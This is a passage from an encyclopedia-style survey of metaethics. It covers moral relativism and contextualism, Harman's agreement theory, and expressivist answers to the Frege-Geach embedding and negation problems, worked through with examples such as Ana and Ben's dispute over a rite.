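The context of use, *u*, is the situation in which someone utters the sentence, including who is speaking, where and when. The context of assessment, *a*, is the situation of anyone who considers whether the utterance is true, possibly centuries later. N(*u*) is the code of the speaker's culture, and N(*a*) is the code of the assessor's. In the second formula, *u* does not affect which code counts, though we would still need it to interpret a word like "I" or "yesterday".

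Truth relativists hold that the same proposition can be true relative to one moral code and false relative to another. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, compares this to the way truth can vary with time. "The United States has a black President" was true when he wrote it, and on one familiar view the same proposition was false in Dolley Madison's day.

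"True relative to Ana's code" also does not mean "believed by Ana". She may misunderstand her culture's code and believe that lending money at interest is wrong when the code permits it. Her belief is then false relative to that code. Kölbel says that people ought not to believe what is untrue relative to their own perspective, a rule that has a point only if people can hold such beliefs.

Relativists must then explain what property Ana is ascribing to the rite if the truth of her claim varies in this way. If it were the property of violating her own culture's code, the view would turn back into contextualism. Suikkanen thinks the best answer is to treat the proposition that the rite is wrong as the set of all pairs of a possible world and a code such that the code forbids the rite as it is in that world. The drawback is that the proposition no longer simply represents how things are.

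On an intermediate view, the sentence expresses the same proposition whoever says it, as truth relativists hold, but the speaker's context determines which moral code applies. Brogaard (2008) defends a version she calls "perspectivalism" in *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism*. The table compares how the views treat one exchange about a rite that Ben's people perform in culture B. Ana says "The rite is wrong" and Ben says "The rite is not wrong".

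| View | What Ana says | Is it true? | What Ben says | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent relativism, with the code in the content | The code of B forbids the rite | False | The code of B does not forbid the rite | True |
| Contextualism, with the speaker's code | The code of A forbids the rite | True | The code of B does not forbid the rite | True |
| Perspectivalism | The rite is wrong | True, as Ana uses it | The rite is not wrong | True, as Ben uses it |
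| Truth relativism | The rite is wrong | True assessed from A, false assessed from B | The rite is not wrong | False assessed from A, true assessed from B |

For simplicity, the contextualist row gives the older version, in which the code itself is part of what Ana and Ben say. Dreier's version would replace the codes with the properties they pick out, and the truth values would stay the same. The second row also shows why critics accuse contextualists of making Ana and Ben talk past each other, and the last two rows show why other critics suspect a contradiction.

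Brogaard gives an argument against contextualism that involves only one speaker. John used to say that female infibulation is wrong. He visits a country where people practise it, changes his mind, and says it is not wrong. When Mary reminds him of his earlier view, he says, "I know. I was mistaken." If contextualism is right and each remark was about the standards John held at the time, he should say he was right both times. We treat "tall" this way, since someone who has called Michael Jordan tall for a man and not tall for a basketball player does not take back either remark. Truth relativism fits John's answer, because on that view he now assesses his earlier claim by his present standards. Moral realism fits it too, since a realist would also expect people who change their minds to say they were mistaken.

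Niko Kolodny and MacFarlane give a second argument, which concerns "ought". They argue against a more technical form of contextualism based on the work of the linguist Angelika Kratzer. On this account, the context supplies a range of possible worlds and a moral standard that ranks them. "Ben must not perform the rite" is true if he does not perform it in any of the top-ranked worlds.

Suppose ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and a rescuer doesn't know which. She can block one shaft against a flood. All ten live if she picks the right one and die if she picks the wrong one. If she blocks neither, one dies. It seems clear that she ought to block neither. But in every top-ranked world, she has blocked a shaft and all ten survive.

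Contextualists can answer that the standard should rank her options by their expected results. If the two shafts are equally likely, blocking one of them leads to five deaths on average, while blocking neither leads to one. Truth relativists say instead that "She ought to block neither" is true relative to what the rescuer knows, but false relative to what a better-informed adviser knows. On either view, the rescuer and the adviser may share a moral code, so the example is evidence that "ought" depends on information but does little to show that it depends on culture. Stojanovic notes that MacFarlane has never worked out his theory for words like "good" and "bad", though others have sketched how it would apply to them.

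### What makes a code the code of a culture?

These formulas all refer to a culture's code without explaining what determines it. On the simplest account, the code forbids whatever most members of the culture disapprove of. On another, it consists of their basic standards and whatever those standards imply. The two accounts can give different results because people's particular opinions don't always fit their principles. Suppose nearly everyone in culture A approves of the branding at the naming feast but also accepts, as a more basic standard, Ana's principle against hurting babies for the sake of a ceremony. The branding is not wrong by culture A's code on the first account, but it is wrong on the second, which means most people in culture A are mistaken about their own morality.

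A relativist can move further from actual opinion and ask what people would approve of if they were better informed, more consistent and more imaginative. Harman took a step in this direction in 1978, when he held that a moral demand applies to people who accept it and to people who fail to accept it only because of ignorance of non-moral facts, unfinished reasoning, or a defect such as confusion. If Ben would give up the rite after thinking it through, the demand not to perform it already applies to him.

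This makes relativism easier to believe but also makes it depend on a guess about psychology. If everyone would accept the same demands after enough reflection, the differences between codes would disappear. Harman thought the differences would remain. He cited the Hopi, who according to Brandt did not accept as strong a demand against hurting animals as middle-class Americans did, and professional criminals who kill without qualms and without any mistake of fact or reasoning. He admitted that the psychological theories of the time supported different conclusions.

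Dissenters, and people who belong to several groups at once, cause trouble for every account of this sort.

### Harman's agreements

Harman's best-known answer is that a code comes from an agreement. He proposed this in a 1975 article, later published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). People have an agreement, in his sense, if each intends to follow some plan or set of principles on the understanding that the others intend to follow it too, even if they have never put it into words.

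Harman thought tacit bargaining would explain why most people regard the duty not to harm others as stricter than the duty to help them. Rich and poor, strong and weak all gain from a rule against harming each other, but under a rule requiring aid, the rich and strong would give the most help and receive the least. Bargaining between these groups should therefore produce a strong rule against harm and a weaker one requiring aid. Babies take no part in the bargaining, so on this theory a rule that protects them has to come from what adults care about.

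In the 1975 article, Harman limits the thesis that moral judgments depend on agreements to what he calls "inner judgments", which are judgments that someone ought or ought not to do something, or that it was right or wrong *of* them to do it. Such a judgment implies that the person has reasons to act that the speaker endorses. Harman assumed that these reasons must come from the person's own goals, desires or intentions. Calling somebody evil, inhuman or a traitor is not an inner judgment and has no such implication.

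Harman supports the distinction with examples of people and creatures whom our moral considerations cannot motivate. In one, beings from outer space who care nothing for human life attack us. We would resist them and think of them as terrible enemies, but Harman finds it odd to say that they ought not to attack. In another, a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up to respect only "the family", sets out to kill a bank manager named Ortcutt. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that it would be wrong of the employee to kill Ortcutt, though we can call the killing itself wrong.

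Harman says the same about Hitler. "It was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak to him, and he denies that the size of the crime explains why. Stalin also had millions killed, but if we imagine a Stalin who dreaded it and went ahead only because he thought the alternative was worse, it no longer sounds odd to say that it was wrong of him.

Harman represents the logic of inner judgments with the four-place formula Ought(A, D, C, M). A is the agent, D is a type of act, C is the considerations in play, such as a promise A has made, and M is certain motivating attitudes. The formula means roughly that, given A's attitudes M and the considerations C, the best reasons favour A's doing D. In Brogaard's example, "Jane ought to return the book she borrowed" means that the best reasons favour Jane's returning it, given her promise and the attitudes she shares with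 the speaker and the intended audience. Harman also hypothesises that M consists of intentions to keep to an agreement.

The agent and the speaker must normally share these attitudes, so the theory combines agent and appraiser relativism. If Ben has no part in the agreement that Ana accepts, she cannot properly say it is wrong of him to perform the rite. She can still call him a savage, call the rite terrible and try to stop it. Her general sentence, "Torturing babies is wrong", may not be an inner judgment, since it condemns a kind of act without saying it is wrong of anyone in particular to do it.

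The Hitler example is less persuasive than Harman needs it to be. A remark can be too weak without misusing words, and many people would say that it was certainly wrong of Hitler to order the extermination, and much worse than wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, many would also say that a moral judgment can apply to people whether or not it could motivate them.

In the 1990s Harman gave a broader formula, which the philosopher Stephen Stich quotes in *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*: for the purpose of assigning truth conditions, "it would be morally wrong of P to D" is short for the same judgment "in relation to moral framework M". Harman explains elsewhere that a framework is a set of moral demands that the person has strong reasons to obey. Stich complained that his grandmother would not understand "assigning truth conditions", and that without an account of its purpose nobody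 can tell a good assignment from a bad one.

Harman, in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, replied that grandmothers are quite good at judging whether someone is right about what is moving. People who have never heard that motion is relative still respond to motion relative to some obvious background, and it makes sense to count their judgments true when they judge that motion correctly. He proposed treating ordinary moral judgments the same way, even when the people making them think morality is absolute. But the two cases differ in how people respond when someone points out the other framework. A passenger who says that her cup isn't moving will readily agree that it is moving relative to the track. Ana may grant that culture B's code permits the rite and still refuse to say that Ben is right.

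Harman's reply also makes him hard to classify. Brogaard counts him as a contextualist, but Harman describes relativism as primarily a claim about the world, that nothing is right or wrong except in relation to a framework. In 1978 he had said that only relativists' own moral judgments contain an implicit reference to a code. On that view, Ana's sentence could be true in relation to the morality she accepts even if she isn't a relativist and has no code in mind.

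### Prinz's sentiments and Wong's limits

Jesse Prinz bases relativism on feelings rather than agreements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that an act is wrong if and only if some observer has a sentiment of disapproval towards it, and right if and only if some observer has a sentiment of approval. Without relativity, the rite would be both right and wrong, since Ana disapproves of it and Ben approves. Prinz therefore makes each judgment's truth relative to the sentiments of the person who makes it. On this view, a culture matters only through the sentiments its members come to have.

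Prinz's evidence consists of empirical studies linking moral judgment with emotion. Non-cognitivists can cite the same studies, because they also expect people who condemn an act to have feelings about it. The studies cannot easily show whether Ana's sentence is true because of her disapproval or merely expresses it.

David Wong accepts that there is more than one true morality but denies that every code is as good as any other. In *Natural Moralities* (2006) and *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), he argues that the function of morality is to help people cooperate despite conflicting interests and to help individuals order their aims and lead worthwhile lives. Given human nature, only some codes can do this well. An adequate morality must, for example, include some norm of reciprocity, and its demands must be justifiable to the people who live under it without relying on falsehoods.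 A code that keeps one group in servitude by teaching that its members are naturally inferior fails this last condition. Several codes can still be adequate. One may give priority to individual rights and another to the ties of family and community, and Wong thinks that neither need be mistaken.

The basic rule allows such limits. Stojanovic stresses that relativists need only claim that some moral sentences, not all, are true relative to one acceptable code and false relative to another. A society's acceptance of female genital mutilation, for instance, does not show that its norms on the matter belong to an acceptable morality. If every acceptable code forbids torturing babies, Ana's sentence is true relative to all of them, and Ben cannot make his denial true by appealing to his culture's norms.

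Wong's own conditions less clearly exclude culture B's code. Adults who torture babies in a rite might cooperate well enough with each other, and babies cannot reciprocate or ask for a justification. A relativist could add a condition that directly protects babies, but would then have to say whether it holds for everyone or only relative to some further standard. Stojanovic calls this perhaps the most pressing question for relativism.

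## Does "wrong" keep its meaning inside longer sentences?

People say that torturing babies is wrong, but they also ask or wonder whether it is wrong, and argue about what follows if it is. Critics of expressivism object that the theory makes "wrong" ambiguous. Some mean that the word's meaning would vary between speakers, and others that it would vary with the word's position in a sentence.

### One word, many speakers

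Expressivists hold that "Torturing babies is wrong" is the conventional way to express disapproval of torturing babies, whoever says it, much as "ouch" is the conventional way to express pain. "Wrong" can therefore mean the same thing when Ana and Ben say it, even though each expresses their own disapproval, because its meaning depends on the type of state expressed. If a change of speaker were enough to change the meaning, every word would be ambiguous. "Grass is green" expresses Ana's belief when Ana says it and Ben's when Ben says it, yet nobody concludes that the sentence has two meanings.

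Because the link is conventional, the sentence keeps its meaning even when the speaker feels nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to apologising, which a person can do without being sorry. The reply requires that everyone who uses the word expresses the same type of attitude. If Ana's "wrong" expressed resentment and Ben's expressed contempt, the charge would apply again. Expressivists who can't say which attitude is the moral one therefore haven't fully answered it.

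### The argument of Geach and Searle

The objection about where "wrong" appears in a sentence is much harder to answer. The British logician Peter Geach and the American philosopher John Searle raised it independently in the 1960s. Geach credited the underlying point to the German logician Gottlob Frege, and philosophers now call the objection the Frege-Geach problem, or the embedding problem.

Frege argued that a thought stays the same whether or not anyone asserts it. Someone who says "It is snowing" asserts that it is snowing. Someone who says "If it is snowing, the children will want to play outside" does not, and may not know whether it is snowing. But "it is snowing" means the same in both sentences. Geach (1965) remarks in *Assertion* that a listener who misses the word "if" can mistake the rest for an assertion, and the speaker then has to explain, "I only said 'if.'"

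Moral sentences occur in "if" clauses too, and people reason with the results:

- If torturing babies is wrong, paying someone to torture babies is wrong.
- Torturing babies is wrong.
- So paying someone to torture babies is wrong.

This is an instance of modus ponens, the form of argument that goes from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q". The objection to non-cognitivism runs as follows:

1. A person can sincerely accept the conditional (the "if" sentence) without disapproving of torturing babies. Ben, who sees nothing wrong with the rite, can agree that if torturing babies is wrong, so is paying for it.
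2. So the words "torturing babies is wrong" do not express disapproval when they stand in the "if" clause.
3. If their meaning consists in expressing disapproval, they must mean something else in the "if" clause than they mean on their own.
4. An argument is not valid if it relies on words that change their meaning along the way.
5. But the argument about paying for torture is valid.
6. So the meaning of "torturing babies is wrong" does not consist in expressing disapproval.

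Woods, in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, illustrates the fourth step with the word "bank". Barclays is a bank, and banks are the shores of bodies of water, but it does not follow that Barclays is the shore of a body of water.

In Geach's own example, a father reasons that if doing a thing is bad, getting your little brother to do it is also bad. He adds that tormenting the cat is bad, and concludes that getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad. "Bad" occurs four times and has to mean the same each time. But the father isn't condemning anything in his first premise. If he were, he would have to be condemning "just doing a thing", as Geach puts it.

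Geach anticipated the reply that the same words can have different uses on different occasions. He agreed, but denied that their use can change between a sentence and a conditional containing it when both are premises in the same argument. He also applied this point outside ethics. J. L. Austin had suggested that a person who says "I know Smith's Vermeer is a forgery" is giving a guarantee, not describing herself. Geach replied that this sentence can also be a premise, as when someone reasons that if I know the painting is a forgery even though I am no art expert, it must be a clumsy one. Anyone who thinks "I know" gives a guarantee has to explain how a guarantee can support that conclusion.

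Searle's version, published in 1962, holds non-cognitivists to a slightly weaker requirement. According to *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* (Schroeder 2008), Searle did not require a word to perform its typical act every time it occurs, as long as its meaning stays connected to that act in the right way. "Promise" meets this requirement, because "I don't promise to do it" means that I am not promising. But "This isn't good" doesn't mean that I am not commending it. Likewise, "if torturing babies is wrong" does not mean "if I condemn torturing babies", since Ana can think that the torture would be wrong whether or not she condemned it.

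The problem also arises outside arguments. "Torturing babies is wrong" answers the question "Is torturing babies wrong?", and it could hardly do so if "wrong" meant something different in each. Ana may also hope that an act isn't wrong, or wonder whether it is. Schroeder notes that non-cognitivists need to explain "hopes that" and "wonders whether" as much as "if", and that they have made very little progress with such verbs.

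### What Hare promised

Hare answered in 1970 that everybody faces a version of this problem. "This is not green" is true in different circumstances from "This is green", but nobody infers that "green" is ambiguous. The word contributes the same thing to both sentences, and "not" acts on that contribution. A non-cognitivist can say the same about "wrong". On its own, "Torturing babies is wrong" is suited to express disapproval. Someone who uses it inside a longer sentence need not express that disapproval, but the disapproval still helps determine what the whole sentence is suited to express.

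This shows that step 3 of the objection is unjustified, since a word can make the same contribution to two sentences that do different things. But Hare did not say what "if" does to the attitudes it connects, and not every answer would work. Schroeder mentions a rule on which "not" turns every speech act into a promise to get married before July. Such a rule would make the meaning of "not wrong" depend on the meaning of "wrong", but it would not describe how "not" works in English. Non-cognitivists need a rule for "if" that also explains why the argument about paying for torture is valid.

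Non-cognitivists can take some encouragement from commands, which also combine with "if". "If there's beer in the fridge, get me one" makes sense, and we understand what "get me one" contributes. But Woods points out that commands only fit into the main clause. "If get me a beer, there's beer" is gibberish, whereas "If murder is wrong, it's fun" is merely odd. Moral sentences can go wherever descriptive ones go, so a theory modelled on commands doesn't explain the "if" clauses Geach asked about.

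### Blackburn's attitudes towards attitudes

Blackburn supplied a rule in 1984. He proposed that a moral conditional expresses an attitude towards a combination of other attitudes. In the version Schroeder discusses, anyone who accepts "If torturing babies is wrong, paying someone to do it is wrong" disapproves of a certain state of mind:

B!(disapproving of torturing babies while not disapproving of paying for it)

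Ben can have this attitude without disapproving of torturing babies, just as he can accept the conditional. Suppose Ana accepts the conditional and also disapproves of torturing babies, but doesn't disapprove of paying for it. She is in the state of mind she disapproves of. Blackburn says such a person has "a fractured sensibility". She can repair it by disapproving of paying for torture or by giving up one of the premises, the options she should have if the argument is valid.

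Critics reply that a flawed sensibility is not a contradiction. Someone who thinks that stealing is wrong and steals anyway is at odds with herself too, but she hasn't contradicted herself. Mark van Roojen turned this complaint into a counterexample in 1996. Adapted to torture, it goes:

- Torturing babies is wrong.
- It is wrong to disapprove of torturing babies while not disapproving of paying for it.
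- So paying someone to torture babies is wrong.

This argument is not valid. Imagine a tyrant who burns down a village whenever someone in it condemns torture but doesn't condemn paying for it. It might then be wrong to have that combination of attitudes, whether or not paying for torture is wrong. But on Blackburn's theory, the premise about the combination expresses the same attitude as the conditional in the original argument. If his theory explains why the original is valid, it implies that this argument is valid too.

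The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* (2023) makes a related point with the sentence "Laughing is wrong, but I don't believe that it is." Saying this would be self-defeating, just like saying "It is raining but I don't believe that it is." But the sentence about laughing could be true, since the speaker might be mistaken. A theory that explains contradiction by conflict within the speaker risks counting that sentence as a contradiction.

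Woods adds that people don't always disapprove of their own inconsistencies. He feels no self-loathing at the thought that some of his beliefs contradict others. People can also disapprove of states of mind that have nothing logically wrong with them. Someone might disapprove of every outlook that includes approval of anything involving chickens. If she then approved of a chicken dinner, she would be in a state she disapproves of, but she wouldn't have made a logical mistake.

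One defence is that the sense of "express" that fixes meaning is narrower than the everyday one, so two sentences can voice the same attitude without meaning the same thing. Blackburn instead changed the theory in 1988, taking complex moral sentences to express commitments. Anyone who accepts "Murder is wrong or stealing is wrong" commits herself to disapproving of at least one of the two, but not to disapproving of either one in particular. Similarly, the conditional about torture commits Ana either to tolerating the torture of babies or to disapproving of paying for it. She can't tolerate the torture while she disapproves of it, so she can keep her commitment only by disapproving of paying for it.

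This avoids van Roojen's counterexample, because the conditional no longer expresses disapproval of a state of mind. It also handles conditionals that mix moral and factual clauses better than the 1984 theory did. On the 1984 theory, "If torturing babies is wrong, the priest will go to prison" seems to express disapproval of people who condemn torture without believing that the priest will go to prison. On the later theory, it commits a speaker who condemns torture to believing that he will. But the later theory still assumes that tolerating an act and disapproving of it conflict as contradictory beliefs do. Schroeder objects that this is just what an expressivist has to explain.

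### Can "true" do the work?

Some philosophers think all this machinery is unnecessary. According to minimalism about truth, to call a sentence true is only to affirm it. Geach himself observed that "it is true that p" scarcely differs from plain "p". If the minimalist is right, then anyone who understands "Torturing babies is wrong" can also understand this:

"Torturing babies is wrong" is true if and only if torturing babies is wrong.

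The sentence now has a thin truth condition, and the usual rules of logic apply to it. A simple rule for "if" is that a conditional is false when its "if" clause is true and its main clause is false, and true otherwise. An argument is valid if the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion. These rules make the argument about paying for torture valid, and "wrong" has the same thin truth condition wherever it occurs. A non-cognitivist could accept this and still deny that moral sentences represent the world.

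Dreier's reply, in *Expressivist embeddings and minimalist truth* (1996), uses an invented word, "hiyo". As the Stanford Encyclopedia retells the story, people begin by calling out "Hiyo, Bob!" to get Bob's attention. Later they call out "Bob is hiyo" and do the same thing with it. This sentence has the grammar of a description, so it fits into longer sentences. The minimalist can add that "Bob is hiyo" is true if and only if Bob is hiyo, and supply the rules for "if". But now consider:

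If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about.

Dreier suspects that we have no idea what a conditional beginning "If Bob is hiyo" means. We know what people do when they call out "Bob is hiyo", we know the grammar, and we know which inferences the conditional permits, but we don't know what it would be to suppose that Bob is hiyo. If the facts the minimalist relies on don't give "hiyo" a meaning in an "if" clause, they don't explain how "wrong" has one there.

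A minimalist could answer that English speakers have used "wrong" in "if" clauses for centuries, whereas nobody has used "hiyo" at all. This difference is real, but it doesn't help a non-cognitivist, who has to explain that established use by starting from disapproval. Philosophers still disagree about what, if anything, has to be added to minimalism. Schroeder states the whole problem without using the words "true" and "false", and concludes that no theory of truth can solve it by itself. *Expressivist truth* takes a more promising approach, adding an account of "true" to an expressivist theory of meaning that is already in place.

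### Gibbard's model at work

Gibbard's model does say what a person supposes when she supposes that an act is wrong. She supposes whatever the sentence rules out among the pairs of facts and norms. The argument about paying for torture turns on norms alone, so we can leave the facts aside and compare three systems:

| System | Torturing babies | Paying someone to do it | "If torturing babies is wrong, paying someone to do it is wrong" | "Torturing babies is wrong" |
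|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | Forbids | Forbids | Keeps n1 | Keeps n1 |
| n2 | Forbids | Permits | Excludes n2 | Keeps n2 |
| n3 | Permits | Permits | Keeps n3 | Excludes n3 |

The conditional excludes n2, the only system that forbids torturing and permits paying. The premise "Torturing babies is wrong" excludes n3. Only n1 remains, and it forbids paying. Someone who accepts both premises has therefore already excluded every system that the conclusion, "Paying someone to torture babies is wrong", excludes.

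The general rules are short. Write [p] for the set of systems that a sentence p leaves open.

- [p and q] contains the systems that are in both [p] and [q].
- [if p, then q] contains the systems that are in [q] or not in [p].
- An argument is valid if no system is left open by all its premises and excluded by its conclusion.

In the example, [torturing is wrong] is {n1, n2} and [paying is wrong] is {n1}. The conditional leaves open {n1, n3}. Only n1 is in both {n1, n2} and {n1, n3}, and it is also in [paying is wrong]. Adding a fourth system that permits torturing but forbids paying would not change this result, because the conditional would leave that system open but the premise about torturing would exclude it.

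This answers the charge of ambiguity, because "Torturing babies is wrong" contributes the same set, {n1, n2}, whether Ana asserts it or uses it in an "if" clause. She rules out n3 when she asserts the sentence itself, but not when she asserts only the conditional, so Ben can accept the conditional without giving up his view of the rite.

The model also avoids van Roojen's counterexample. "It is wrong to disapprove of torturing babies while not disapproving of paying for it" excludes systems that permit this combination of attitudes. A system can forbid both that combination and torturing babies but still permit paying for the torture, so the bad argument is invalid in this model.

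Sentences that mix morals and facts need no special treatment once the model includes facts again. "If the rite is wrong, the priest will refuse to perform it" excludes every pair in which the norms forbid the rite and the priest performs it. "If it is snowing, the children will want to play outside" excludes pairs based only on their facts. The word "if" follows the same rule in both sentences. This matters because, as Woods notes, we can turn "If stealing is fun, it's not permitted" into "If stealing is permitted, it's no fun", which reads more like a description of stealing, and it would be strange if this rewording changed the meaning of "if".

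The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a moral realist could use the same pairs to represent beliefs about moral facts, and that a relativist could use them too. To make the account non-cognitivist, Gibbard has to add that people exclude a system of norms by planning or by accepting norms, not by forming beliefs about what is right. This is fairly clear for a simple sentence, where someone who rules out n3 has decided against torturing babies. Someone who accepts only the conditional has decided neither for nor against it, but she has decided that whatever norms she ends up with won't be n2. This seems a recognisable state of mind, though real people's plans are patchier and less consistent than the complete ones in the model. Schroeder's deeper objection is that Gibbard takes for granted that for every state of mind in the model there is another that disagrees with it. That assumption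 matters most for the sentence "Torturing babies is not wrong."

Hybrid theorists propose another solution, in which moral sentences express a belief as well as an attitude, and the belief explains their logic. Woods considers Gibbard's model one of the most flexible and interesting attempts at a solution, and warns against assuming that expressivists can't explain what they haven't yet explained, since their theories of meaning have "barely left their infancy".

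### From an attitude to a belief about the priest

Even a complete solution might leave a puzzle about reasoning, which Cian Dorr raised in 2002. Suppose Ana is undecided about whether the rite is wrong, but she trusts the priest's judgment and believes that he will refuse to perform it if it is wrong. She later concludes that it is wrong and infers that he will refuse. Her inference is valid on Gibbard's model. But if the expressivist is right, only her attitude had changed before she drew it. It looks like wishful thinking for her to form a new belief about what the priest will do when she has learned nothing new about him or the rite.

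Some philosophers reply that the puzzle disappears once expressivists have solved the embedding problem. Van Roojen disagrees. Ana can't consistently accept both premises and reject the conclusion, but logic alone doesn't determine which of the three she should change. Normally she would decide that by looking at the evidence, so expressivists need to explain how evidence can bear on an attitude. Hengst (2022), in *Expressing Moral Belief*, challenges Dorr's assumption, arguing that under certain conditions it is reasonable to base a factual belief on a desire-like state. This is somewhat plausible if Ana came to condemn the rite by thinking hard about what it does to the baby, since the priest can be expected to think about the same things, but less plausible if she condemned it because she was in a bad mood.

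### The relativist's rule for "if"

Relativists can answer Geach much more quickly. Their basic rule, on which "X is wrong" is true relative to N if and only if N forbids X, doesn't mention asserting or disapproving, so it applies to an "if" clause exactly as it applies to a whole sentence. Two more rules complete the account:

- "If p, then q" is true relative to N if and only if p is not true relative to N or q is true relative to N.
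- An argument is valid if and only if its conclusion is true relative to every N relative to which all its premises are true.

If both premises about torture are true relative to any code N, the conclusion follows by ordinary logic, with truth relative to N in place of truth. Since "Torturing babies is wrong" is true relative to N, N forbids torturing babies. Since the conditional is true relative to N, N either doesn't forbid torturing babies or forbids paying for it. N does forbid torturing babies, so it also forbids paying for it, and the conclusion is true relative to N.

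The derivation holds the code fixed throughout, but the code can change during a conversation. Suppose culture A's code is n2 in the table above and culture B's is n3. Ben says, "If torturing babies is wrong, paying someone to do it is wrong." This is true relative to n3, because n3 doesn't forbid torturing babies. Ana says, "Torturing babies is wrong," which is true relative to n2. A listener who combines the two remarks will conclude that paying someone to torture babies is wrong, even though both codes permit it.

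For a contextualist, both speakers have told the truth by their own codes. The listener's mistake, on this view, is the same as that of someone who hears Inma say "If I am tired, I have been working" and Tarek say "I am tired", and concludes that Tarek has been working. Logicians deal with "I" by requiring the same speaker throughout an argument, and contextualists can likewise require the same code. But everybody notices when "I" refers to a different speaker, whereas people routinely take a moral premise from someone else and reason from it without asking which culture it came from.

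Truth relativists avoid this difficulty because each assessor applies one code to everything she hears. Ben's conditional is false as assessed from culture A, so Ana should reject it, and Ana's premise is false as assessed from culture B. One premise is false in each case, so nobody is led from truths to a falsehood. Gibbard gets the same result, since on his view Ben and Ana accept different premises.

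One person's code can also change. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this against hybrid theories on which the speaker's attitudes determine what property "wrong" stands for, and the problem applies equally to Dreier's contextualism. If Ana's moral outlook changes after she accepts one premise but before she accepts the next, "wrong" stands for two different properties in her argument, so Geach's charge of equivocation is correct. On Gibbard's account, she has changed her mind and may have to withdraw the earlier premise, but "wrong" keeps its meaning.

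Agent relativists have a different problem. In "If it is wrong for Ben to torture a baby, it is wrong for Ana to pay him to do it", they judge Ben by his culture's code and Ana by hers. Each clause means the same wherever it occurs, so modus ponens is still valid. But people who say the sentence usually think that Ana would share the guilt because of what Ben would be doing. On agent relativism, whether Ben breaks his code has no bearing on whether Ana breaks hers, unless hers forbids paying people to break their own codes.

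### "If" clauses the speaker rejects

People often accept moral conditionals whose "if" clause they think is false. For example, in *Relativism Has Issues With Making Sense of Moral Conditionals*, the blogger bothsidesbrigade accepts that if it is wrong for two men to date, it is also wrong for them to marry, but doesn't think either is wrong.

The relativist's rule makes such conditionals true too easily. Relative to a code that permits men to date each other, "If it is wrong for two men to date, it is wrong to drink tea" is true simply because its "if" clause is false. But the simple rule has the same defect in factual conditionals such as "If Paris is in Spain, tea is poisonous", and so does Gibbard's rule for "if". Many philosophers of language therefore replace the rule with one that considers the most similar situations in which the "if" clause would be true. A relativist can assess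 Ben's conditional about torture in the same way, by considering the codes most similar to his own that forbid torturing babies and asking whether they also forbid paying for it.

The blogger's main complaint is about which part of a conditional the code applies to. If it applies to each clause separately, the little-brother conditional means that a code which forbids lying also forbids getting your little brother to lie, but nothing guarantees that it does. If it applies to the conditional as a whole, the speaker is describing what her own moral commitments imply, but the conditional about the two men doesn't seem to depend on any commitment of hers. If it applies only to the main clause, the "if" clause supposes that something is wrong independently of any code, but relativists think nothing is wrong in that way.

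On the simple rule, the first two readings agree about when the conditional is true, so the relativist needn't choose between them. The missing guarantee isn't a problem only for relativists. One reader, who is not a relativist, objected to the blogger that realists also can't guarantee that if lying is wrong, getting someone to lie is wrong. Another, who defends subjectivism, replied that some moral systems may imply this conditional and others may not, and that people can spend their lives working out what their own system implies, as rabbinical students do. A moral conditional doesn't have to be a truth of logic. We can use modus ponens to work out what follows if the conditional is true, but we may need a moral argument to show that it is true.

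The blogger's better example is "If torturing babies is wrong, torturing toddlers is wrong." A relativist has to admit this is false relative to a code that protects children only until their first birthday. The blogger considers requiring every code to treat relevantly similar acts alike, but objects that this looks more like a principle of logic than a moral one. The requirement wouldn't help much anyway, because the strange code can count age as a relevant difference. Contextualists and truth relativists can each say that the conditional is true by their own code and that they reject the strange one, but they can call people who live by the strange code mistaken about toddlers only relative to some code.

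Contextualists also have trouble explaining how speakers can wonder whether their own standards are mistaken. Peter, who thinks that only acts producing the most happiness are permissible, might say, "If lying is wrong even when it produces the most happiness, I have often acted wrongly." He doesn't think lying is wrong in such cases, but he can take the possibility seriously. On Dreier's version of contextualism, Peter's word "wrong" stands for failing to produce the most happiness. In his "if" clause, he would then be supposing that lying fails to produce the most happiness even when it does, which is a contradiction. On the older version, he is talking about his community's standards, which avoids the contradiction, but he isn't wondering what those standards are. A truth relativist can say that Peter is considering what is true relative to a code he doesn't accept.

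## Why "wrong" and "not wrong" conflict

"Torturing babies is wrong" and "Torturing babies is not wrong" contradict each other. Anyone who knows what "not" means can see this, and a person who accepts both sentences has made a logical mistake. On most theories of meaning, the sentences contradict each other because they can't both be true. Expressivists have to explain the contradiction by showing that the sentences express conflicting states of mind.

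Believing that grass is green conflicts with believing that it isn't, so we can explain the contradiction between the two sentences about grass by the conflict between the beliefs. Intentions seem to conflict in the same way. If Ana intends to be in Paris at noon tomorrow and also intends not to be, her intentions conflict, even though an intention is not a belief about how things are. Expressivists have long hoped that disapproval works like intention. But some philosophers think that intentions conflict only because intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. If they are right, expressivists lose their best example of a conflict that doesn't depend on beliefs.

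### Three places for "not"

In 1999 the philosopher Nicholas Unwin pointed out a more specific difficulty. "Ana thinks that torturing babies is wrong" has room for "not" in three places, but "Ana disapproves of torturing babies" has room for it in only two. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, sets out the sentences side by side. With Ana in them, they look like this:

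| What Ana thinks | The expressivist's version |
|---|---|
| Ana thinks that torturing babies is wrong. | Ana disapproves of torturing babies. |
| Ana does not think that torturing babies is wrong. | Ana does not disapprove of torturing babies. |
| Ana thinks that torturing babies is not wrong. | ? |
| Ana thinks that not torturing babies is wrong. | Ana disapproves of not torturing babies. |

If Ana has never considered whether torturing babies is wrong, she does not think that it is wrong. If she thinks that it is not wrong, she has concluded that torturing babies is permissible. If she thinks that *not* torturing them is wrong, she has concluded that torturing them is required. "Torturing babies is not wrong" expresses the second of these thoughts, which the expressivist cannot put into words.

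Schroeder has a short proof that the thought that an action is not wrong can't be disapproval of something else. The proof is easier to follow with dancing as the example, since most people think it isn't wrong to dance and isn't wrong not to. It assumes that two states of disapproval conflict when a person can't do both of the things disapproved of.

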